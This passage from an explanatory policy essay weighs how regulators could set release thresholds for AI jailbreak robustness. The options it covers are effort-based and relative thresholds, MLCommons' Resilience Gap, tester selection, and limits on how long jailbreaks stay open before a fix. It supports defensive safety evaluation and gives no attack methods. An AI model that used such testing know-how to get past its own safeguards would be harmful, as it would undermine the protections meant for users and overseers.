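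An effort threshold therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how much legitimate use the safeguards block. Special access for verified researchers, which OpenAI offers in biology and cybersecurity, can reduce this blocking for some users. It helps less with programmers who trigger a security filter while fixing ordinary code.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

A relative threshold could require each new model to be at least as hard to break as the previous one, with the same testers and software. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill. But small declines can accumulate: if the rule allows a 20% drop from the previous model to account for chance, the effort needed to break a model could fall by two-thirds over five releases without any of them failing the test. Comparing every model with one fixed older system would prevent this.

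MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, uses a different relative measure, the Resilience Gap. It is a system's rate of safe replies without jailbreaks minus its rate under known jailbreaks. A system that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 percentage points, while one that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of 10. The second looks more resilient but gives more unsafe replies in both conditions, so a release rule would need to consider the rate under attack as well as the gap.

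Another option is to require a minimum amount of testing without a successful break. This is easy to verify, but it gives developers a reason to hire weak testers or discourage good ones. An outside body could choose the testers and check their skill by first having them attack an older system whose difficulty is known. Anthropic has a related goal of making its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

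Regulators could also set a limit on how long a jailbreak keeps working. Suppose attackers take an average of 60 days to find a new one after each fix. If every jailbreak lasts 30 days, the model is open to attack a third of the time. If the developer finds and fixes each one in two days, that share falls to about 3%. If jailbreaks still lasted 30 days, the share would fall that far only if attackers took an average of 900 days to find each one.

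Missed jailbreaks weaken this approach considerably. If the developer fixes nine out of ten within two days but the tenth lasts 180 days, the average is almost 20 days and the model is vulnerable about a quarter of the time. The developer's published average could still be two days, because it can't include jailbreaks the developer never discovers.

To find jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse of Fable 5, has pledged round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels, and has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers often lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A limit on repair time should therefore start when someone first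 tries to report the jailbreak, so that a company can't meet it by being hard to reach.
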